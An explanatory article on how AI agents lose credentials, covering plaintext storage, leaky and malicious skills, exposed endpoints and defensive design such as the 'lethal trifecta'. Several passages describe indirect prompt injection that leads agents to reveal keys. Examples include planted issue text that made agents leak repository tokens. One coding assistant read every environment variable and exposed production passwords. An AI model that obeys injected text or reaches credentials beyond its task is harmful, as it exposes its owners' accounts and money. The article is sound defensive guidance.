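# Credential Theft from AI Agents: Injected Instructions, Malicious Extensions and Exposed Endpoints

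## How agents hold credentials and how they lose them

An AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to tools, so that the model's output can trigger actions such as reading a file, running a command, sending a message or changing a record in someone's account. Many of these actions need permission from another service, which the agent gets by presenting a credential. Credentials are secrets that prove the right to use a service, such as API keys (long strings that a provider issues to programs), access tokens, passwords and private keys. A working agent usually has access to several, often stored in plain text on the machine where it runs, because it has to find them when nobody is there to type them in.

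Credential theft is much older than agents, but agents gather many secrets in one place, alongside a lot of unvetted text and code.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer messages an agent, asking it to fix the bug in issue 212 and open a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a shared codebase). In a self-hosted agent, the message first reaches the gateway, the long-running process that receives messages for the agent, holds its settings and starts its tools. To receive messages, the gateway has to log in to the chat service with a bot token, which is the first credential the task uses.

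The agent program now combines standing instructions, the developer's message and descriptions of the available tools into text for the model. This text is the start of the context window, the text a model can read at a given moment, which will soon also include files and tool output. The program sends the text to the model provider and puts the provider's API key in the request header, outside the context window, so the model can't read the key.

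The model cannot open issue 212 itself, so it returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The agent program then carries out the call. The tool may belong to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. That server fetches the issue from the code-hosting site with an access token from its own settings. The agent program appends the text of the issue to the context window as tool output and sends the whole context to the provider again. A bug fix may repeat this loop dozens of times.

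When an agent runs tests that need a database, the test process reads the database password from an environment variable or a settings file. Normally the password stays inside that process. But if a test fails and prints its connection settings, the password becomes tool output and then enters the context window, the next request to the provider and probably the agent's own transcript. It can remain stored for a long time. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that commonly record recent conversations in a local database and keep longer-term knowledge in another store for later retrieval.

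Finally, the agent pushes the changed code, using the version-control program and a private key on the disk. It then opens the pull request with the access token from before, and the developer gets a link.

This one small job used five credentials. The model did not need to read any of them, because the programs around it presented them all. The access token may also cover every repository the developer can reach, although the job involved only one.

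### Why a copied token works

Most of the secrets in that example are bearer tokens, credentials that work for anyone who presents them, with no further proof of identity. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that many services let a logged-in user generate keys so that programs can open sessions on the user's behalf without an interactive login. An overnight script, for example, cannot answer a prompt on somebody's phone. The service therefore checks the user's identity once, when the user creates the key, and afterwards relies on the key alone. It accepts a thief's copy as readily as the owner's, and because the owner's copy keeps working, no failure reveals the theft.

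Browser sessions have the same weakness. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes thieves who replay a stolen session token, the string that keeps a user logged in, to skip both the password and the multi-factor check. Kirk's team at the identity company Okta analysed a batch of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI providers and dozens of valid API keys in plain text.

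An organisation can make stolen copies of a key less useful by restricting the key to a known range of network addresses. As Kirk notes, a copy then fails from anywhere else. With a private key, the owner signs a challenge and never sends the key itself, so someone who records the exchange gains nothing reusable. But a thief who can read the agent's disk can copy the key file, and unless a passphrase or a hardware chip protects the key, the copy is as useful as a bearer token.

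(One trap in the vocabulary: model providers also call the small chunks of text by which they bill "tokens". "Token jacking", a common name for the theft of paid model access, plays on both meanings.)

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A thief's code usually gets access to the key file by running as the user. Desktop and server operating systems mostly decide access by account, so if a developer may read a file, nearly any program the developer starts may read it too, whether or not it needs to. Under this arrangement, called ambient authority, a program may use every right of its account without asking for each one. This is why a text editor can normally open the developer's cloud keys, and why an agent can too. Some systems do separate programs, as phones do with apps, but an agent on a laptop or a rented server does not get that separation unless somebody sets it up.

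Agents rely more heavily on ambient authority than an editor does. Wang and colleagues list file systems, command lines, browsers and application services among the things an OpenClaw agent reaches directly. Third-party additions share this access. A plugin is code loaded into the agent program itself, and it runs with that program's rights. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. Its scripts ordinarily run under the same account as the agent.

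Hardy (1988) named the general problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts a "nearly true" episode from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put optional debugging output, and one named the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing data was lost. Hardy argues that no single line of the compiler was wrong. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped for long, since the list of sensitive files keeps growing. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies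 a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have produced one for the billing records.

An agent fits the description of a deputy because it holds the developer's rights and takes in text from people who have none of them. Its position is worse than the compiler's in one respect, because a model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's issue text as a single sequence of text in the same context window, whereas Tymshare's user supplied the file name in a slot meant for file names.

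### Three kinds of theft, and plain accidents

An agent can leak a credential by accident, without an attacker prompting it. It copies the credential into a commit, a log or a chat reply, much as the failing test printed a password, and somebody finds it later. Unit 42 lists code repositories and poorly secured file shares among the places where thieves look for keys.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, email or code issue, and the model follows them. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise a page that contains hidden instructions to disclose information from the agent's context. In the bug-fix job, an attacker could plant instructions in issue 212 itself if strangers can file issues on the project.

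From here on, "extension" means any third-party addition to an agent, whether a skill, a plugin or a tool server. Once a user installs a malicious extension, its code can often read the credential files directly, so the attacker may not need to deceive the model.

An endpoint is a network address where a gateway, tool server or database accepts requests. An exposed endpoint accepts them from anyone, so an outsider may be able to read stored settings or control the agent. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes a campaign in early 2026 in which attackers used automated scans to find unprotected endpoints, including those of MCP servers, tested what access they gave, and resold that access.

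Any of these thefts still has to end with exfiltration, which means moving the data to a place the attacker can read. The routes also combine easily. For instance, an injected instruction can get the agent to install a malicious skill. Microsoft has argued that the risks converge for this kind of agent.

### How the pieces arrived

Programmers were discussing prompt injection in 2022, mostly as something a user did to a chatbot. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from a third party through retrieved content. They demonstrated it on systems built on the models of the time, but few of those systems held much worth stealing.

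In late 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol, which gave developers a standard way to attach a tool server, with its credentials, to any compatible agent. Anthropic introduced the skill format in 2025. Because a skill can be little more than a text file, almost anyone can write and share one.

OpenClaw combined these parts on ordinary people's machines. It is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer or server, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal, and works with models from several providers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It spread quickly in January 2026. During that month its name changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then, on 30 January, to OpenClaw; older security reports use the name that was current when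 they were written. By early March it had 247,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Wang and colleagues later counted more than 330,000.

ClawHub and Moltbook, two services connected to OpenClaw, come up often in reports of credential theft. ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry of skills, from which users install what other people have uploaded. Moltbook is an internet forum for agents, most of them running OpenClaw. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it that March. Agents on Moltbook routinely read posts by strangers' agents while they have access to their owners' credentials.

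OpenClaw has matured since, but its default security has lagged. Version 2.0, from August 2026, still kept passwords and API keys unencrypted in its secret store on disk. Its sandbox, which limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach, was off by default.

### What a stolen key is worth

The value of a stolen credential depends on what it gives access to. A cloud key gives access to servers, and a token for publishing software packages gives access to other people's machines. Unit 42 describes self-propagating packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, which steal credentials from a developer's environment and then infect the other software that developer releases. The key to the model gives no access to files, but it has its own resale market.

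Resellers run relay servers, which Unit 42 calls transfer stations. A customer sends a prompt to the relay, which forwards it to the real provider with a key from its pool and returns the answer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an academic study of this trade, traces the demand to high prices and to regional restrictions that shut out researchers in countries such as China. It also notes that providers' terms forbid reselling keys. Kirk found discounts of 70 to 90 percent off standard subscription prices. In *LLMjacking*, David (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group found an unlimited plan at about $60 a month, which Google believes runs on stolen keys.

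Cheap access does not always come from stolen credentials. Kirk describes resellers who open fake accounts in bulk and pool the free credits that cloud companies give to new customers and startups. One such service had nearly 900 active users.

For the owner of a stolen key the damage can grow very fast, because many providers set no ceiling on usage and send the bill at the end of a cycle. The reported losses are large:

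- Thieves used $600,000 of credits on a key they took in March 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and nobody noticed for weeks, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR was not paying for that usage.
- Customers of the hosting company Railway faced $740,000 in fraudulent charges after a breach there exposed their AI keys, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026).
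- Google's group, as David relays it, saw victims lose more than $100,000 in a single day, and some reach $1 million in total.
- Unit 42 handled cases in which exposed credentials were at work in a transfer station within minutes, with nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped it.

These are dramatic cases, and several come from companies that sell protection against this kind of theft. Kirk also mentions a bill of nearly $1 million, in wording close enough to Unit 42's that it may be the same incident, so the figures should not be added together. The figures also don't measure what the thieves earned. At Kirk's discounts, METR's $600,000 of usage, obtained with one credential, would sell for between $60,000 and $180,000.

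Unit 42 warns that buyers are also at risk, because a transfer station may send their prompts to an inferior model or search their sessions for sensitive data. An agent run through such a service resends its context window on every round of the loop, so the reseller also receives any password the window contains.

Some of the resold access powers further attacks. In November 2026 three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes them as saying that automated attack frameworks, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", keep the cost down. The officials don't say what share of attacks uses open models and what share uses resellers, and many may involve no stolen key. *Stolen AI API keys are paying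 for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) provides more direct evidence, relaying a finding by the security company Bitsight that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. Kirk points out that stolen access also makes an attack much harder to trace to its real source.

The same tools speed up the search for the next key. The British officials wrote that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

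## Listing the credentials an agent can reach and finding accidental leaks

If attackers can find a forgotten key in minutes, its owner needs to find it first. That requires an inventory of every credential that the agent, or a program running beside it, could read. Most of the entries are ordinary files, and some are accidental copies.

### Making the inventory

An agent with ambient authority can read whatever its account can read, so the inventory begins with the machines and accounts the agent runs on. It should include build servers as well as laptops. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, analysed 6,943 machines infected in the supply-chain attack Shai-Hulud 2 and found 33,185 different secrets on them, nearly five per machine. Automated build and test servers made up 59 percent of those machines.

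For each account, the owner then searches the places in the table below and notes what each credential gives access to, when it expires and who can revoke it. The notes should leave out the credential itself. A person or a plain script should run the search, because anything the agent finds enters its context window as tool output.

| Place | Who can read it | How it can enter the context window |
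|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The program that received them, the programs it starts, and usually others under the same account | A command or a failing test prints them |
| .env files and cloud configuration files | Any program under the account, and anyone with the repository if a developer commits the file | The agent opens the file while setting up or debugging a project |
| SSH keys | Any program under the account, though a passphrase makes a copy harder to use | Rarely in normal work, because the connecting program uses the key; any file or shell tool can still read it |
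| Browser sessions | Programs under the account, within the limits that the browser and operating system set | A browser tool returns cookies, stored data or a page that displays a key |
| The agent's own settings | The agent, its plugins and other programs under the account | The agent opens its settings to change or repair them |
| Memory and instruction files | The same programs, and anyone with the repository if the file is in a project | The agent loads them on purpose, often at the start of a session |
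| Transcripts | Any program or user with access to the files | The user resumes a session, or a memory search retrieves an old one |
| Logs | The same, plus anyone who receives a diagnostic report | The agent reads a log to find a fault |
| Backups and copies | Whoever can read the backup store, often a different group of people | A file search turns up an old copy |

Environment variables are easy to expose in bulk. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the environment variables on the computer instead, exposing production passwords and HR tokens. It also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

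Kevin Roleke deliberately produced a milder version in April 2026. He planted realistic secrets in six sample projects, put a logging proxy between the coding agents and their model providers, and asked the agents to look around the code and help with setup. Every agent sent at least one secret to its provider in every run on every project. This was a small personal experiment, and the prompt strongly encouraged the agents to open configuration files, although developers do use such prompts.

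A logged-in browser is a less obvious item on the list, but an agent that controls one can act in the owner's accounts without reading a cookie. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* therefore recommends a dedicated browser profile for a company agent, with no personal accounts or password managers signed in.

The same page maps OpenClaw's storage and advises owners to assume that anything in the program's state folder may hold secrets. Chat-service logins, MCP server tokens and model-provider sign-ins are spread across several files and databases there. Sandbox workspaces also collect copies of files that tools have handled. The owner may not have typed in all of these credentials. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that guided setup now begins by scanning the machine for existing AI sign-ins and API keys, then tests and saves the chosen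 one.

Exposed credentials are also common in MCP server configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in these files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. It partly blames quick-start guides with instructions to paste credentials directly into the file.

A coding agent loads instruction files, which contain notes about the project, when it starts, so any key in them is in the context window from the first request. Radware's *The New .env* reports model-provider keys, payment keys and production database passwords in these files. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, it appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so a check of the README would have missed it.

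### What plaintext storage exposes

Agents have often stored credentials in plain text. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* describes an earlier version of OpenClaw that kept tokens and API keys in unencrypted files. It gives a critical rating to the risk that other users of the same machine could read the state folder. OpenClaw now recommends permissions that let only the owner's account open the folder, and its diagnostic tool can warn about looser ones.

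According to OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*, the unencrypted secret store in version 2.0 relies on file permissions for protection. The store separates "protected" values from "agent-readable" ones. It can place a protected value in an approved web request without showing it to the model, as the credential brokers in a later section do. It passes an agent-readable value to commands as an environment variable, and a command that receives one can print it or send it anywhere.

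Encrypting the stored credentials would help against someone who copies the disk or a backup without the decryption key, but it would do little against malicious code running under the agent's account. The agent has to decrypt the credentials without a person present, and the malicious code could usually do the same. Full-disk encryption, which OpenClaw recommends, protects them only while the machine is switched off.

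Owners can also keep a credential in an external vault and leave only a reference to it in the settings file. OpenClaw supports this for many credentials, but the owner must opt in for each one. The old plaintext often remains after the move. An audit tool checks for it in the main settings file, sign-in profiles, .env files and generated model lists, and according to the documentation, owners shouldn't consider the move complete until the audit is clean. Even after a clean audit, backups and copied settings files may hold the old values. Owners should treat those values as live secrets until they delete the files or move them out of the agent's reach.

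Transcripts and logs are harder to clean, since nobody decides what goes into them. A transcript can contain a pasted password, the contents of a file or the output of a command. OpenClaw always removes text resembling a credential from both, and owners can add patterns to the redaction. But redaction depends on recognisable formats, so it may miss a password that a person made up. OSV's *CVE-2026-62211* (2026) also records a flaw in versions before 2026.6.1 that let less trusted callers export session records without proper redaction. On a shared machine, the browser profile is another place to check, because version 2.0 keeps an unencrypted snapshot of the transcript there to start faster, as Pogorelec notes.

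### Secrets in published files

Some leaks happen because a developer publishes a folder without knowing what the agent has written there. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs an unfamiliar shell command. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains that if the developer permanently allows the command, Claude Code saves its exact text in a settings file inside the project folder. Any password in the command is saved with it, and the next public commit or package release may include that file.

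*The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro searched GitHub for such secrets and found 2,539 distinct ones in 1,994 repositories. Accounts of the breakdown differ. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in the settings file and another 1,160 in version history, a shared settings file and saved chat transcripts, which leaves 257 unaccounted for. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the file. On either account, searching only the current version of the settings file would miss a large share of the secrets.

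TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports an earlier scan of about 46,500 npm packages. The settings file was in 428 of them, and 33 copies (about one in 13), spread over 30 packages, contained live credentials. Fewer than one in a thousand of the scanned packages leaked credentials this way.

The fix takes little work. SecurityBrief reports that the researchers advise excluding the agent's folder from packages, keeping the settings file out of the repository, and doing a trial run to list a package's contents before releasing it. The contents of versions that are already public need to be checked too.

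Screenshots are worth searching as well as text files. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes agents that posted internal images, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations. A screenshot of a settings page could expose a key in the same way.

### A study of 17,022 skills

Skills also leak credentials, and *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often. The study used a random tenth of the 170,226 skills in a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace, taken on 12 February 2026.

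A keyword search excluded 8,343 of the 17,022 sampled skills because they contained no credential terms. In the written instructions of the remaining skills, the next filter kept passages that paired a credential with an action such as sending or storing it, and passages that resembled prompt injection or an attempt to persuade someone to reveal a key. In code, it kept credentials that flowed into a network call, a log or a file. This left 3,156 candidates.

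The team ran each candidate in a sandbox with Claude Code as the agent. They supplied fake credentials in environment variables, settings files and the skill's own parameters. Each fake had a unique marker, as in the canary tests of a later section, so the team could trace a leak to one skill and one run. They then tested every candidate under two conditions, three times each:

- In the normal condition, the agent received a task based on the skill's own description.
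- In the adversarial condition, content that the skill read during its ordinary work, such as a web page, contained a planted instruction to reveal the key.

A skill went forward if it showed signs of a leak in at least two of the three normal runs, or in at least one adversarial run. The threshold for normal runs was stricter to screen out flukes, whereas one successful attack was enough to demonstrate a weakness. These criteria flagged 1,427 skills.

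Three of the researchers compared each flagged skill's behaviour with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills whose use of the credential was declared and necessary. A weather skill, for example, has to send its key to the weather service, and the sandbox could not distinguish that from theft. The researchers attributed 437 of the remaining 520 skills to negligence and judged the other 83 malicious.

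| Behaviour in the sandbox | Benign | Negligent | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked reliably only under attack | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| Leaked reliably in normal use, and also under attack | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| Leaked reliably in normal use, but not under attack | 907 | 181 | 11 |
| Total | 907 | 437 | 83 |

The researchers sorted the problems into ten patterns. Four come from negligence and account for 1,371 of the 1,708 issues they counted. One skill can have several issues and fit more than one pattern.

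| Negligent pattern | Issues | Skills | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | 1,007 | 352 | The skill prints credentials in debug output or returns them in a response |
| Hardcoded credentials | 249 | 107 | The developer leaves a real key in the code, documentation or settings |
| Insecure storage | 110 | 77 | The skill passes a credential as a command or web-address parameter, where other programs and logs can pick it up |
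| Artifact leakage | 5 | 5 | A key stays behind in a temporary file, cache or command history |

The six malicious patterns account for the other 337 issues: 176 involve remote control of the machine, 116 disguised code, 28 direct credential theft, 12 sending data out, 4 hijacking the machine's computing power and 1 keeping lasting access to the machine. Credentials are at risk in more than the 28 direct-theft cases, because an attacker with remote control can read the credential files without further help from the skill.

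In 397 of the 520 cases, the researchers could see the leak only by considering the written instructions and the code together, so scanning just one of them is not enough.

Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages of 72 percent of the hardcoded cases, and infer that coding assistants spread insecure habits. The figure alone isn't enough to show this, because AI assistance may be just as common among skills that leak nothing, and the paper doesn't compare the two groups.

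### Why a debug print leaks in an agent

Developers who are unsure whether a login works often add a debug line that prints the token. This is usually harmless, but if the line stays in a published skill, the token can leak. The agent program captures everything the script prints, because the model needs the output to determine whether the script worked, so the token enters the context window and goes to the model provider. For the rest of the session, anyone who can put text in front of the model can ask it to repeat the token, including another user of a shared agent or a stranger whose web page the agent reads.

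One Google Workspace skill in the study printed both an access token and a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens when old ones expire. The researchers extracted both tokens in the sandbox through an indirect prompt injection, without attacking the code.

Skill developers can avoid these leaks by never printing credentials. Where a skill does print them, Chen and colleagues recommend that the agent program remove recognisable credentials from the output before it reaches the model. Redacting only the transcript is too late, because the model provider has already received the credentials and the model can still repeat them.

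### How much leaks without an attacker

Information exposure makes up 73.5 percent of the negligent issues and 59 percent of all 1,708 issues. These figures count print statements rather than skills, and one skill can contain several.

A bigger problem is that the figures for normal use are hard to reconcile. Chen and colleagues state that 466 of the 520 affected skills leak in normal execution. But 237 of the 520 leaked at most once in three normal runs, which leaves 283 that leaked at least twice. For the 466 to be right, at least 183 of the 237 must have leaked in exactly one normal run, yet the paper describes all 237 as behaving normally when nobody attacked them. More likely, the 466 includes skills that leaked either in normal runs or under attack.

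The paper describes the other 54 skills as containing hardcoded credentials and never leaking while running. This is also puzzling, because only skills that showed a suspicious sign while running reached the manual review.

The more conservative number for leaks without an attacker is therefore 283, or 1.7 percent of the sample. All 83 malicious skills are among them, so only 200 of the 437 negligent skills leaked reliably by themselves. The other 237, more than half, became a practical problem only once hostile content arrived. At least 152 of the 352 skills with information exposure did not leak reliably in normal runs, which complicates the account of debug printing. Perhaps the print statement was on a path that ordinary tasks seldom reach, such as an error handler, or the model revealed the credential only in response to the planted text.

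Other limits of the study probably make its counts too low. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, examined one function at a time, and could lose track of a secret when a program copied it to another variable. Malicious code that waits for a particular trigger may not have run during a two-minute test. The keyword search would have excluded any malicious skill that never mentions credentials.

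All the skills also came from a single February snapshot of one marketplace. Wake Forest University's *AI agents are all the rage* puts SkillsMP at more than 1.6 million skills, over nine times the size of that snapshot. The sample is large enough to estimate rates within the snapshot, with a sampling error of about a quarter of a percentage point either way for the 3.1 percent rate and about a tenth of a point for the 0.5 percent malicious rate.

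### What the rates mean for twenty installs

If a user installs 20 skills, each drawn independently from a marketplace with these rates, the chance of getting at least one leaky skill is 1 − (1 − 520/17,022)^20, or about 46 percent. The same calculation gives about 9 percent for the 83 malicious skills and about 28 percent for the 283 skills that leaked reliably in normal use.

People choose popular skills, follow recommendations and take several from the same developer rather than installing skills at random. Popular skills may get more scrutiny, or they may spread the same mistake further. Bad skills also come in clusters. Chen and colleagues traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. I would not use these percentages to predict one user's experience, but they do show that even a rate of 3 percent per skill adds up quickly for an agent with many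 skills.

### Why Snyk found a higher rate

*280+ Leaky Skills* (2026), by the security company Snyk, reports a rate more than twice as high. Snyk scanned all 3,984 skills then on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, and found that 283 of them, 7.1 percent, mishandled secrets. The SkillsMP study also has a figure of 283, but this is a coincidence. Snyk left active malware out of its count, so the fair comparison is with the 437 negligent skills in that study, which are 2.6 percent of its sample. At Snyk's rate, 20 random installs would have about a 77 percent chance of including at least one skill that mishandles secrets.

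Most of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Snyk counted skills whose instructions make the agent handle a secret as text, whether or not anyone saw it leak:

- An email skill told the agent to save its API key to memory and to give the user an inbox address with the key inside it.
- A shopping skill had the agent collect card numbers and security codes, put them into commands and, with permission, remember them for later purchases.
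- A prediction-market skill told the agent to store its key in memory or a settings file.
- A logging skill exported old sessions without redaction, so any secret from an earlier task could end up in a new file that people might share.

All of these put the secret in the context window. The memory instructions also bring it back in later sessions and leave it in a plain file, where a malicious skill can look for it. But some of this handling is openly declared and serves the skill's purpose, and the SkillsMP researchers cleared skills on those grounds. Counting the 907 benign cases alongside the 437 negligent ones would have made their rate 7.9 percent. The two groups are not equivalent, but the difference shows how much the rate depends on the definition.

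The methods and the registries differ too. Snyk scanned a whole registry with its own commercial analyser and describes no sandbox runs, whereas the SkillsMP study tested a sample and included a manual review of every flagged skill. ClawHub's skills are made for a personal assistant and often connect to users' email, shopping or chat accounts, so they may handle more credentials. Neither rate can be assumed to hold for skills in general.

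### Deleting a leaked secret is not enough

After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills. The paper reports in one place that developers fixed 91.6 percent of the hardcoded cases, which would be 98 of the 107, and in another that all 107 repositories removed their secrets, so the exact number is uncertain. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, the independent copies that other developers make of a repository. Deleting a credential from the original repository doesn't remove it from a fork unless the fork's owner also applies the change there.

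Version history causes the same problem within a single repository, because a line deleted from the current file remains in earlier versions. The owner of a leaked credential should therefore revoke it at the service that issued it and create a replacement before cleaning up the files. The replacement should not go in the place where the old one leaked, or the next print statement or saved approval will expose it too.

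## Judging what injected instructions can steal

More than half of the negligent skills in the SkillsMP study leaked reliably only when they read a planted instruction. An agent without a careless skill has the same problem if it reads strangers' text while it can reach a credential and has some way to send that credential out. The owner can't control that text, but can work out in advance which credentials an injected instruction could expose and where the agent could send them.

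### From hostile text to a stolen credential

The theft takes four steps. First, hostile text enters the agent's context window, perhaps in an email, a web page, a code issue, a shared document or a database row. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack may need no direct input from the user. For example, an agent that checks a mailbox every hour reads whatever has arrived. Hostile text can also be in skills and tool descriptions, which the next section covers.

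Second, the model takes the text as an instruction. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A database, for instance, can accept a query with marked slots and treat whatever fills them as data. A language model receives commands and data in one sequence of text. Markers show which passages come from the owner and which from a tool, and models are trained to give the owner's passages priority, but nothing enforces this learned tendency. Google DeepMind wrote that models "sometimes struggle to differentiate" between real user instructions and commands hidden in retrieved data (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A model may also ignore an instruction in one phrasing and follow it in another.

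Third, the agent reads a secret, or already has one in its context. File permissions and approval prompts can stop an agent from opening a key file, but they don't protect a token that debug output has already put in its context.

Fourth, the secret leaves through a channel the agent is allowed to use, such as a comment or a web request.

Hours or days can separate these steps. SecurityWeek gives the example of an email that plants an instruction to reveal details whenever a later email contains certain trigger words. A message the agent reads in the morning may therefore cause it to leak a key that enters its context that afternoon.

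### Exits for stolen data

An exit is any channel that carries data to somewhere the attacker can read it. Most agents have several, and the owner set up most of them for good reasons.

| Exit | How a secret leaves | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | The agent opens an address, fills in a form or calls a service, and the request contains the secret | Whoever runs the receiving site |
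| Messages | The agent sends an email or chat message, perhaps with a file or screenshot | The recipients, and anyone who has taken over their accounts |
| Comments | The agent replies to an issue, support ticket or document | On a public project, everyone |
| Commits | The agent writes the secret into a file or commit message and pushes it | Anyone with access to the repository or a fork |
| Rendered images | The agent's reply includes an image whose address contains the secret, and the chat program fetches the image automatically | Whoever runs the image server |
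| Logs | A command or automated job prints the secret | Anyone who can view the job's output |

Rendered images are an easy exit to overlook because the user doesn't click on anything and may see only a broken picture. Removing a tool doesn't always close the exit it provided. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes an Okta test of OpenClaw in which the agent had no browser tool but reached a website with a command-line program. An agent that can run arbitrary commands can reach the web unless something outside the agent blocks its network access. A later section covers such blocks.

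The list of exits includes resellers of model access, as described in the first section. It doesn't normally include the model provider, because someone who planted text in an issue can't read the provider's records.

### The three conditions

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three conditions that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If any one is missing, an attacker may still cause other harm with injected text, but can't use it to steal data.

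In October 2025, Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the rule requires supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting a file, which can do damage even if no data leaves.

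An owner can apply either version with a table:

1. Give each kind of session its own row. Everything that shares a context window or a memory file counts as one session.
2. List every input that someone outside the trusted group can write, including small fields such as titles and file names.
3. List every secret the session can reach, whether or not the task needs it. The inventory from the previous section supplies most of these.
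4. List the exits, including those that a general tool such as a command line makes possible.
5. Find the rows with an entry in all three columns, and empty one of them.

The secrets column should also include secrets that somebody else's system stores as data. A customer database may hold login tokens. A mailbox receives password-reset links and one-time codes, so an agent that reads it can often get into other accounts without finding a key file.

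### The table for a coding agent that reads public issues

The developer from the first section, who asked for a fix to issue 212, might use the same agent for several jobs on a public project.

| Session | Untrusted input | Reachable secrets | Exits | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort new issues | Titles and text from anyone | Provider key and repository token in environment variables | Public comments, job logs | Take away the secrets and let a separate program apply a label from a fixed list |
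| Fix issue 212 | The issue, its comments and any pages they link to | Bot token, provider key, access token for every repository, database password, private key | Pull requests, pushes, web requests, logs | Take away the secrets, as described below |
| Reorganise private code | None, if only trusted people wrote the files it reads | The same five | Pushes, web requests | Nothing, as long as the agent reads no issues or web pages |
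| Publish a release | None, if a person has reviewed everything in it | Publishing token | The public package registry | Keep outsiders' text out, including pull-request titles in the release notes |

The first two rows meet all three conditions. For issue 212, the developer can't remove the untrusted input, since the job is to act on what the stranger wrote. Removing every exit would also be difficult, because the job produces a public pull request. The remaining option is to remove the secrets. The agent can work in a clean environment with a copy of the public code and a throwaway database whose password works nowhere else. A program outside that environment can attach the provider key to model requests and push the branch afterwards, using a token that covers only this repository. An injected instruction that takes over the session can then expose only the public code and the throwaway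 password.

The agent can still write malicious code into the branch. Many projects run automated tests on each new branch, and if the test job has real credentials in its environment, the agent's code can read them there. The developer should run those tests without secrets or review the branch before they start.

Splitting the job between two sessions doesn't keep untrusted input away from the secrets. If a session without secrets reads the issue and writes a summary for a session with them, the summary may repeat the injected instruction. It is safer to pass on only a value from a short fixed list, such as "crash" or "wrong result", or to have a person write the handover. Memory files cause the same problem. If a session without secrets can write to an instruction file that a session with secrets loads the next day, the two sessions belong in one row.

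The rule excludes much useful work. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the mailbox and sends replies meets all three conditions by design, and removing any of them would make it much less useful. Its owner has to rely on approval or on the model's resistance to injected instructions, both of which are weaker protection than the rule.

### Demonstrated thefts of credentials

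Researchers at Johns Hopkins University attacked a setup very similar to the one in the first row of the table. GitHub can start an agent automatically when someone opens an issue or a pull request, and the agent runs in a job that holds a repository token and often other keys. In April 2026 the researchers showed that text in issues and pull requests could make agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reveal those credentials. The stolen credentials came back through GitHub, so the attacker needed no server and limiting other network traffic wouldn't have helped.

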